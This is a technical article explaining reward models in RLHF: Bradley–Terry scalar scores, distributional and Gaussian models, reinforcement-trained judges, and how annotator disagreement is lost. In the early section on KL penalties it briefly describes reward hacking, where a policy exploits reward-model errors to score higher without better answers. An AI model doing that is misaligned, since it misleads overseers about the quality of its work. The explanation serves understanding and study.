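# Reward models that output a single score or a distribution, and their training by supervised or reinforcement learning

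## What a reward model is, and the two ways of classifying it

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and estimates how good the answer is. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement, because training a chatbot on feedback requires rating every answer it produces during training, and there are far too many for people to read. Developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train the reward model on them, and use it to score the other answers.

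Replacing human judgments with a reward model loses some information. People often disagree about which answer is better, and a model trained on a sample of their choices can score some answers more reliably than others. How much the reward reflects this disagreement and uncertainty depends partly on whether the model outputs one number or a distribution of possible scores, and partly on whether its developers train it by supervised learning or reinforcement learning.

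### From human choices to a trained policy

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator labels the better one. The two answers with this label are called a preference pair. Sometimes another language model does the labelling, mainly because human labelling is expensive (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*).

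The developers then fit the reward model to a large set of such pairs. In the most common design, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a number. Fitting pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the first answer's score minus the second's.

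The policy, the language model that writes the answers, comes last. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, the part that returns the rewards. But developers have to train the reward model on people's preferences.

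With nothing to hold it back, the algorithm would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, however odd the text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),$$

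where $r$ is the reward and the KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The strength $\beta$ sets the price. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was under the reference model contributes a charge of $0.1\times\ln 20\approx 0.30$ reward points.

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples $N$ answers from the language model without training it further and keeps the one with the highest score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, classifies best-of-N as a training-free strategy. It requires $N$ generations for every answer a user sees.

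Both uses search for high scores, and some scores are high by mistake. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, without giving better answers. Selection alone can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose all the candidate answers are equally good, and the reward model's error on each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. A single answer has an average error of zero. Among four answers, at least one has the $+1$ error in 15 cases out of 16, so the winner's score overstates its quality by 0.875 on average, even though it is no better than the others. Reinforcement learning can go further, since the policy can learn to produce the kind of answer that gets the $+1$ error. The KL penalty slows this down, but it penalizes distance from the reference model whether or not the reward is wrong there.

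### One number or a distribution

A single-score reward model returns one number per answer, which papers also call a "point estimate" or "pointwise" reward. A distributional reward model returns a probability distribution over possible scores. For example, suppose annotators rate two answers on a five-point scale. They all give the first a 3, while half give the second a 1 and the rest give it a 5. A single-score model that learns the average returns 3 for both answers, but a distributional model can return a different distribution for each.

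Spread in a reward has two sources. Disagreement (aleatoric) uncertainty arises because people, or one person on different occasions, judge the same answer differently. If half the guests at a dinner find the curry too hot, asking more guests will measure that proportion more exactly but won't settle whether the curry is too hot. Model (epistemic) uncertainty arises because the reward model was trained on too little data to predict the answer's score reliably. Similarly, you don't know whether a café that opened yesterday has good coffee, but a few visits would tell you. More labels of the right kind reduce model uncertainty but not disagreement uncertainty.

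The spread in a reward model's output can represent either disagreement among annotators or uncertainty in the model itself, and you can't tell which from the shape of the output. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) represents disagreement, using a five-way classifier that learns to predict how annotators' ratings of an answer spread over a 1-to-5 scale. The confidence intervals in *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, represent model uncertainty, which comes from fitting a reward model to a finite dataset. Bayesian reward models also represent model uncertainty, by learning a distribution over the model's weights instead of one setting of them, as *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains.

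*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for image generators, built at Alibaba, that is harder to classify. The model returns probabilities over score levels, but its training data usually contain only one score per image. The paper treats the result as the model's own predictive distribution over neighbouring scores, not as an observed distribution of annotators' scores. Reading its spread as a measure of divided opinion would be a mistake, or at least would need separate evidence.

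*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of distributional model. Some predict a mean and a variance, some predict probabilities for a set of categories, and some are ensembles, in which several reward models score the same answer and the spread of their scores is used to estimate uncertainty.

Whatever the form of a reward model's output, a stated probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. If a model gives a 70% chance that annotators prefer the first answer in each of a hundred pairs, annotators should prefer the first answer in about seventy of them. The usual measure of calibration, which *RewardUQ* also uses, is the expected calibration error. It is computed by grouping forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between the average forecast and the observed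 frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. For example, suppose 1,000 forecasts fall into two bins. The 600 forecasts in the first bin average 90%, but the observed frequency is 80%. The 400 in the second average 60%, and the observed frequency is also 60%. The expected calibration error is $0.6\times 0.10+0.4\times 0=0.06$.

If the order of the two answers is random, a reward model that always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being the better one is perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration figures should therefore be reported with accuracy figures.

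### Supervised or reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a target, such as a label or a text, and training adjusts the model so that its output matches the target. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output and receives a reward for it, and training makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

"Reinforcement learning" here refers to the training of the reward model itself. The "RL" in RLHF refers to the training of the policy, which learns by reinforcement however the reward model was trained. Training a reward model by reinforcement learning adds another loop, normally run beforehand, in which the reward model is the learner and its rewards are based on human labels or labels from a stronger model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge's probability as the reward in reinforcement learning, but that loop trains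 the policy. A supervised step calibrates the judge's probability by fitting two parameters on a small labelled set.

Reinforcement learning is used to train reward models mainly because of the judge model, a language model that gives its evaluation as text, often with written reasoning before the verdict. A preference label provides the correct verdict but not the reasoning that should lead to it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), on judges for biomedical answers, describes a simple version of this training that follows an earlier recipe, J1. The judge writes its evaluation of a pair, a program extracts the verdict A or B, and the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The updates come from GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled outputs for the same input with their group average. A KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ keeps the judge near its starting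 point.

The same work also trained a judge from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by supervised fine-tuning on about 48,000 completions from a teacher model, so the kind of output doesn't determine the kind of training.

A verdict of A or B is a single output but not a score, though some judges trained by reinforcement learning do return scores. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one that outputs a helpfulness score for each of two answers and then a forced ranking. A correct ranking earns 4 points, an unreadable verdict loses 8, and scores that differ from the labels lose an amount in between. The technical description calls this last penalty "calibration", but it measures the distance between a score and its label, not how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

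Skywork-Reward, which Wu cites as a typical scalar model, learns from human preference data to give each answer one score. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduces the Quantile Reward Model (QRM), which estimates a distribution over rewards and can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained to write down the probability $p$ that answer B is better. In the reinforcement-learning version, each pair has a single label $y$, 1 for B and 0 for A, and the judge's reward is $1-(p-y)^2$. If the judge writes 0.7, its reward is 0.91 when the label is B and 0.51 when it is A.

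| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **One score or verdict** | Skywork-Reward: one number per answer, from preference pairs. *Very crowded.* | J1: a written evaluation that ends in A or B, with reward for the right verdict. *Crowded.* |
| **A distribution** | QRM, by Dorka: a distribution over rewards, from quantile regression. *An established minority.* | The judge of Li and colleagues: a stated probability, with reward for accurate forecasts. *Nearly empty.* |

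Most reward models are in the top left, and Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry kind the most common. The number in the top right grew quickly once reasoning models arrived. *S2J* (2025) lists four judges of comparable size to its own (RISE-Judge, CompassJudger-2, RM-R1 and RRM) that all use the correctness of the judgement as their only reward signal. Distributional models are usually fitted by supervised learning. Fang and colleagues cite nine papers on them, covering three forms.

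The bottom right is a judgement call, since even its best examples fit a little awkwardly. The probability in Li and colleagues' judge covers two possible verdicts, where a distributional reward model in the strict sense covers a range of scores for one answer. Their labels also came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the disagreement in them is simulated. Jin and colleagues' larger model does return a distribution over scores, but its training mixes reinforcement learning with supervised losses. Their comparison table for visual generation includes columns for both choices. Of the thirteen earlier models in it, they mark three as trained by reinforcement learning, and only one of those as giving a score distribution. (The labels are their own reading of other teams' work, so the count is a rough one.)

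### Scalar against text-writing models

Surveys of reward models divide them differently. Zhong and colleagues separate discriminative models, which attach a scoring layer to a base model and return a number, from generative models, which use the language model's ability to produce text. They add a third category, implicit rewards, which come from the policy's own probabilities rather than a separate reward model. Wu distinguishes scalar models, generative models and, between them, "semi-scalar" models that give both a number and a critique. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also separates discriminative from generative models, and *RRC* (2026) calls these the two mainstream types. Zhong and colleagues and Pan and colleagues also sort models by whether they score a whole answer or each reasoning step.

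The familiar division helps a developer predict how much compute a judgement will take and whether it will come with an explanation. It also reflects a change in practice. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows a rubric, and the policy itself acts as the judge.

The expressiveness of an output format is a poor guide to how well it preserves disagreement among annotators. Suppose annotators split 60–40 in favor of answer A over answer B. A judge has the more expressive format, but it may write two pages of reasoning and conclude only "A", which loses the split. A plain scalar model that scores A 0.4 points above B preserves the split, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a 60% probability that A is preferred.

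The two classifications are loosely related. Scalar models are nearly always trained by supervised learning, and reinforcement learning is mostly used for models that write text, though some of those are trained by supervised learning too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train judges that output only a verdict, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train judges that reason first.

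The line between reward models that output numbers and those that output text is also not sharp. Pan and colleagues' generative class includes models whose output is a scalar, the probability of a word such as "yes", and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) has a special class for generative models with scalar outputs. *RLBFF* (2025) presents a model of each type. Its "scalar" model learns to predict Yes or No when asked whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, and the reward is the log-probability of Yes minus that of No; probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. Its "generative" model, trained with GRPO, uses the same difference as its reward. A survey would put the two models in separate families, although both return a single number and the difference between them is in how they were trained.

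## How a single score is fitted to human comparisons, and what it leaves out

Annotators choose between two answers, and the Bradley–Terry model relates these choices to a numerical score for each answer. In its basic form, it assigns every answer a positive strength $p$ and assumes that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. For example, people would prefer an answer of strength 3 to an answer of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four, on average.

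### The Bradley–Terry loss

A neural network can output any real number, so developers write each strength as $p=e^{r}$ and let the network output the score $r$. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, which gives the familiar logistic function, written $\sigma$, of the score gap:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

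Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. The probability of a whole dataset of independent choices is a product, and its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to work with. Flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\right).$$

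The loss is 0.693 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.127 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.127 when it is 2 points behind. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.12 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.88 for the wrongly ranked one, so training mostly corrects mistakes.

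If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and $d$ is A's score minus B's, the average loss is $-0.6\log\sigma(d)-0.4\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.6$, which is zero when $\sigma(d)=0.6$, so the loss is lowest at a gap of $d=\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$. For a 90–10 split, the best gap is about 2.197. A unanimous vote has no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, the same network weights have to fit many similar pairs, which limits the gap, and developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

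This loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 points to both changes nothing, and the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*. A poem that scores 4 therefore isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2. This doesn't harm best-of-N or policy training, which compare answers to the same prompt, but it rules out a fixed threshold, such as showing users only answers that score above 3.

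### Ratings and attributes

Some developers ask annotators to rate each answer instead. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, at least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model has one output for each attribute, and training minimises the squared error between outputs and ratings. If several people rate one answer, their average rating gives the smallest total squared error. A 3 should mean the same thing for any prompt, so these scores can be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley–Terry scores.

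Ratings also record how far apart two answers are. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) object that converting ratings into preference pairs discards this information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. But a five-point scale can miss small differences between answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers and found a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

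Having both helpfulness ratings and preferences for the same answers allowed a fair comparison of regression and the Bradley–Terry loss. 70-billion-parameter models were trained each way and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0% and the plain Bradley–Terry loss 91.5%. Annotators had also marked the strength $m$ of each preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Training the gap between the two answers' scores to exceed $m$, with the loss $-\log\sigma(\text{gap}-m)$, didn't help. Multiplying the plain loss by $m$, so that a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, raised the score to 92.7%. Starting from the regression model and then training with the multiplied loss reached 93.7%.

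A difference of a point or two on one benchmark is weak evidence for choosing either method. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also found that models trained as ordinary classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two other datasets. Bradley–Terry probably remains the default less for its accuracy than because it needs only a choice from each annotator, which is easy to collect.

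ArmoRM, built by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, is trained on both ratings and comparisons. They froze an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model and added a linear layer that predicts 19 attributes, trained by regression on ratings. A small gating network uses the prompt to give each attribute a weight, and the weighted sum is the final score. The gating network is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose an answer gets 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on a maths question would give it a score of 0.74, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on a question about mixing household chemicals would give it 0.32.

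Most of the attribute scores rise with the length of the answer, so ArmoRM first subtracts enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it is built on. That overall score includes some older test sets, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above. Developers can use the attribute scores to see why an answer scored well, but the breakdown doesn't help with disagreement between people. The weights depend on the prompt and not on the person, so a user who wants a short answer and one who wants every detail get the same trade-off.

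Raw scores mean little outside the model that produced them. *reward-lens* (2026) measured average gaps between better and worse answers of 4 to 10 points in a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 points in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's training multiplies its score by a learned factor that starts at 100, which probably explains most of the difference.

### What a gap cannot express

When annotators disagree about which answer is better, developers usually keep only the majority's choice for the Bradley–Terry loss, so a 60–40 split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. They can preserve the split by training on each vote separately or by using a soft label, which records the share of annotators who preferred an answer.

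Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the value a person sees in an answer is its score plus random noise, and the noise has the same distribution for every answer. Fang and colleagues point out that the model therefore can't assign more noise to a divisive answer, so it can fit a split vote only by shrinking the gap between the two answers' scores.

If 60% of readers slightly prefer the first of two nearly identical news summaries, the pair gets a soft label of 0.6 and a score gap of 0.405. Two jokes about a politician get the same label and gap if 60% of readers love the first and hate the second, while the other 40% feel the reverse. Either summary would be acceptable, but either joke would annoy at least 40% of readers, and the reward model's scores don't show this difference.

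In experiments, the gap between the two scores hardly shrinks when annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* trained 8-billion-parameter models on every individual vote in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and tested whether the gap was smaller for pairs that divided the annotators. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.489 on HelpSteer2 and 0.438 on MultiPref. Two public models with 27 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, so size didn't help. A regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when each answer had annotators who strongly preferred it.

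A soft label can reduce the score gap for a training pair. To reduce the gap for a new pair, the model would have to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and these models mostly failed to do so.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Disagreement also affects which answer gets the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that shaped an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Labelling instructions can also be hidden context. One well-known dataset pools comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and the paper links this mixture to jailbreaks.

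Their main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a long-established voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero, which (leaving out regularisation) means that for each answer $a$

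$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

The right-hand side adds up the share of votes that $a$ wins against each rival. The left-hand side is the total that the scores predict. A higher score for $a$ raises every term on the left, so an answer with a larger total must have a higher score. The equation doesn't include how strongly people felt when they voted.

Take three answers and a population in two groups. The numbers in the first two rows are how much each group values each answer.

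| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total share of votes won | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Fitted score | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

The larger group prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so each of those comparisons splits 60–40. A's vote shares add up to 1.2 (0.6 + 0.6), B's to 1.0 (0.4 + 0.6) and C's to 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4). The scores that reproduce these totals are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. A gets the highest score, although B has by far the highest average utility and everyone would be nearly as happy with B as with their favourite.

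Policy training then increases answer A's lead. The policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy gives answer A about 93% of the time, even though 40% of people get nothing from that answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on their votes learns to score that information low. The high-income users gain slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could pay for college.

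A better loss function can't fix this, because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information. If B's utility fell from 0.9 to 0.1 for everyone, the larger group would still rank the answers A, B, C and the smaller group would still rank them C, B, A, so every vote would stay the same. But B would now have the lowest average utility instead of the highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

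Ratings contain some information about how strongly people feel. If people reported their values honestly as ratings, squared-error regression would return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and put B first. Strength labels could help too. Suppose the larger group says A is slightly better than B ($m=1$) and the smaller group says B is much better than A ($m=3$). If developers applied the multiplied loss to these individual votes, B would have a weight of $0.4\times 3=1.2$ against 0.6 for A, and would score $\log 2\approx 0.69$ points higher. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues didn't test this, since they averaged each pair's votes before training. Both methods assume that people mean the same thing by the same rating or label. They also give more influence to people with extreme feelings, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

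Under the Borda count, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, if the smaller group claimed to prefer B to C, B would win every vote against C. B's total would rise to 1.4, and it would beat A. The smaller group would then get an answer it values at 0.9 instead of one it values at 0.

The theorem assumes ideal conditions, with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets often contain just two answers per prompt, as HelpSteer2 does, and with two answers the Borda count is the share of the vote. The scores of all other answers then depend on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover. The same work also shows that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under a mild condition on the noise. The two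 rankings can differ when some answers divide people much more than others.

### How often people disagree

In two datasets with repeated annotations, nearly half the items show substantial disagreement. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps all the individual ratings. On helpfulness, 43.49% of the items had ratings at least two points apart, and 24.34% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators split on overall preference for 45.64% of the items, with at least one favouring each answer. But on harmlessness, all annotators gave the same judgement for 87.11% of MultiPref items. Some of that agreement may arise because two answers to an ordinary question are usually both harmless.

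A count of opposed votes can't separate real differences in taste from mistakes. MultiPref has four votes per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). If one answer in every pair were truly better and each annotator independently picked the wrong one 14% of the time, about 45% of pairs would still get opposed votes. Mistakes alone could therefore explain the MultiPref figure.

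*Diverging Preferences* offers better evidence that much of the disagreement is real. Even without counting pairs where annotators had only slight preferences, it finds divided votes in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. The researchers also looked for causes in samples of the divided pairs. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Underspecified requests accounted for about a fifth in each. For example, when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other started acting as one.

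The researchers inferred these causes themselves, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A plausible reason for a dissenting vote may not be the annotator's actual reason. Still, people do differ about how long an answer should be, and the four annotators probably did so at least sometimes here.

Dataset builders remove much of this disagreement before training the reward model. For the official HelpSteer2 release, Wang, Dong and colleagues kept the three closest ratings for each sample, then dropped about 10% of the samples because even those ratings were too far apart. They acknowledge that some of these differences reflect individual preferences rather than misunderstandings. For the comparison data, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped 10% of the tasks because the preferences were too far apart,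 and also excluded the 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. The latter included pairs with two slight preferences for one answer and one slight preference for the other.

The filtering raised agreement on the comparisons from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878, which was inevitable because the builders deleted the judgements that disagreed. A soft label computed from the remaining judgements would mostly reflect agreement.

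### The case for a single score

Single scores take little labeling and compute to learn and use. A Bradley–Terry model can train on one vote per pair, whereas a dataset like MultiPref collects four. The trained model scores an answer in one pass through the network. After storing the frozen model's outputs, Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's regression layer on a CPU and its gate on a single GPU.

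A single score loses little information where people agree. If nearly everyone judges the same answer harmful, the average, the majority and the Borda count all give the same ranking. In *Diverging Preferences*, single scores also predicted individual choices almost as well as distributions did. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels picked the answer that annotators preferred 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.4% and 68.4% for the best model with a variance for each answer. These results give a developer who only wants to predict individual choices no reason to use a distribution.

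The other argument for single scores is that decisions need a ranking. Best-of-N has to return one answer, and a policy can't be trained towards two contradictory goals at once, so someone has to combine conflicting preferences into one ranking. But when they do this, and by what rule, matters. Suppose a developer knew that A is worth 1 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, and that B is worth 0.9 to everyone. They could rank the answers by average utility or by how the worst-off group fares, and would choose B either way. With only the scores 0.27, 0 and −0.27, they can only rank the answers A, B, C. A distributional reward model can leave the choice of rule open, but if it is trained on the same comparisons, they still don't determine whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

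## Models that predict a mean and a variance

For each answer, a Gaussian reward model returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, which represents how much different people value the answer. The standard deviation can differ between answers, whereas the Bradley–Terry model assumes that judgements of every answer are equally noisy. Fang and colleagues trace the Gaussian model to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 published a method for analysing paired comparisons of social values.

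### Two outputs per answer

Let $\mu$ be an answer's mean and $s$ its standard deviation. The model assumes that each answer's value is an independent draw from its distribution, and that people prefer the answer with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, with mean $\mu_1-\mu_2$ and variance $s_1^2+s_2^2$, so

$$P(1\succ 2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

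where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$.

This formula can distinguish the pair of news summaries from the pair of political jokes, even though readers split 60–40 on both pairs. Since $\Phi(0.253)=0.6$, the gap between the means in each pair must be 0.253 times the square root of the summed variances. If the summaries each have a standard deviation of 0.2, their gap is 0.07. If the jokes each have a standard deviation of 2, their gap is 0.72.

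Siththaranjan and colleagues use this approach in the mean-and-variance version of their method, distributional preference learning. They replace the language model's output layer with one that returns two numbers. One is the mean, and $\log(1+e^x)$ turns the other into a positive standard deviation. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability above, for the answer the annotator chose.

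Suppose two answers have mean scores that differ by 1, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts a 76% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins. The loss is 0.27 if the vote goes to that answer and 1.43 if it doesn't. Halving both standard deviations raises the predicted chance to 92% and changes the losses to 0.08 and 2.54. If the gap stays fixed, the smaller standard deviations give a lower average loss when more than about 85% of votes go to the higher-scoring answer. Training therefore lowers the standard deviation for answers with predictable results and raises it for answers with surprising ones.

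Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the variance to represent hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data. They first tested the model on artificial alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an alternative below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 up, half the population valued an alternative at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. The model correctly gave high variances to the alternatives above 0.8.

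They also used the variance to look for hidden context in a whole dataset, by calculating $r^2$, the share of the total variance in values that comes from differences between the means. A low $r^2$ is a sign of hidden context. They fitted Llama-2-7B models to comparisons for helpfulness, comparisons for harmlessness, and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, GPT-3.5 relabelled a random half of the pairs by the opposite objective, so that the objective could no longer be inferred from the prompt. The $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the mixture.

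Detecting the mixture didn't improve the ranking by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful answer the higher mean in 30.5% of pairs, while a single-score model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1%. The mean-and-variance model beat the single-score model only when the ranking penalised variance.

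### Why comparisons don't fix the variance

Very different means and standard deviations can predict the same votes:

| Gap between means | Standard deviations | Root of summed variances | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.4 and 0.2 | 1.41 | 76% |

Fang and colleagues prove that every preference probability stays the same if you add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. The model is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that different settings of it predict the same data. Adding a constant also leaves the Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, but its noise is fixed, which sets the scale. In a Gaussian model, a standard deviation can be interpreted only relative to the differences between the means.

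Both the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt, whereas with Bradley–Terry scores only the constant can. Comparisons alone therefore aren't enough to conclude that an answer with a standard deviation of 2 is more divisive than an answer to another prompt with a standard deviation of 1.

A further problem is that a single comparison depends only on the sum of the two variances, so we can't tell from it which answer is the divisive one. Standard deviations of 1.4 and 0.2 give the same sum as 1 and 1, though no shared multiplier turns one pair into the other. More answers to the same prompt would help. With $n$ answers, the model has $2n - 2$ unknowns, which are its $2n$ outputs less two for the free constant and multiplier. Two answers leave two unknowns and provide one preference probability, while three leave four unknowns and provide three probabilities. It takes four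 answers to have as many probabilities as unknowns, with six of each, and many datasets have two answers per prompt.

The three answers A, B and C from the previous section show that a model can fit the votes closely and still be wrong about the answers. Everyone valued B at 0.9, while A and C each divided people. A beat B, A beat C and B beat C, each by 60–40. A Gaussian model can give A a standard deviation of 1 and the others 0.05, with means of 0.272, 0.018 and 0. It predicts 60% for A over B, 61% for A over C and 60% for B over C. But it predicts the same percentages if C has the standard deviation of 1, A and B have 0.05, and the means are 0.272, 0.254 and 0. A developer can't tell from the votes whether A or C is the divisive answer, and in fact both are. Both fits also rank A first, although B has the highest average utility.

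Ties carry even less information about the standard deviations, because the model predicts a 50–50 vote whenever two answers have equal means. Some disagreement also never shows up in comparisons. Suppose some readers love poetry and others can't stand it, but everyone finds the first of two poems slightly better. The vote is unanimous, so the fitted standard deviations are small compared with the gap between the means, even though readers differ greatly in how much they value either poem. The formula treats the two poems' values as independent, but here readers who value one highly also value the other highly.

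When each prompt has only one pair of answers, the network has to combine evidence from many prompts to estimate a standard deviation. It can do this because it tends to give similar texts similar outputs. If political jokes keep winning and losing unpredictably against other kinds of answer, the network can learn a large standard deviation for political jokes in general. The artificial test by Siththaranjan and colleagues made this easier, since each alternative could be compared with others across the whole range. On real text, the result depends on which answers the dataset pairs and how the network generalises. When Fang and colleagues trained a plain Gaussian model on HelpSteer2, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information to the means.

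### Measuring overlap and learning from ratings

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, introduce a variant called PURM, which also outputs a mean and a standard deviation. Its preference probability is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all possible gaps:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\int\sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\left(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_2,\ s_1^2+s_2^2\right)dz.$$

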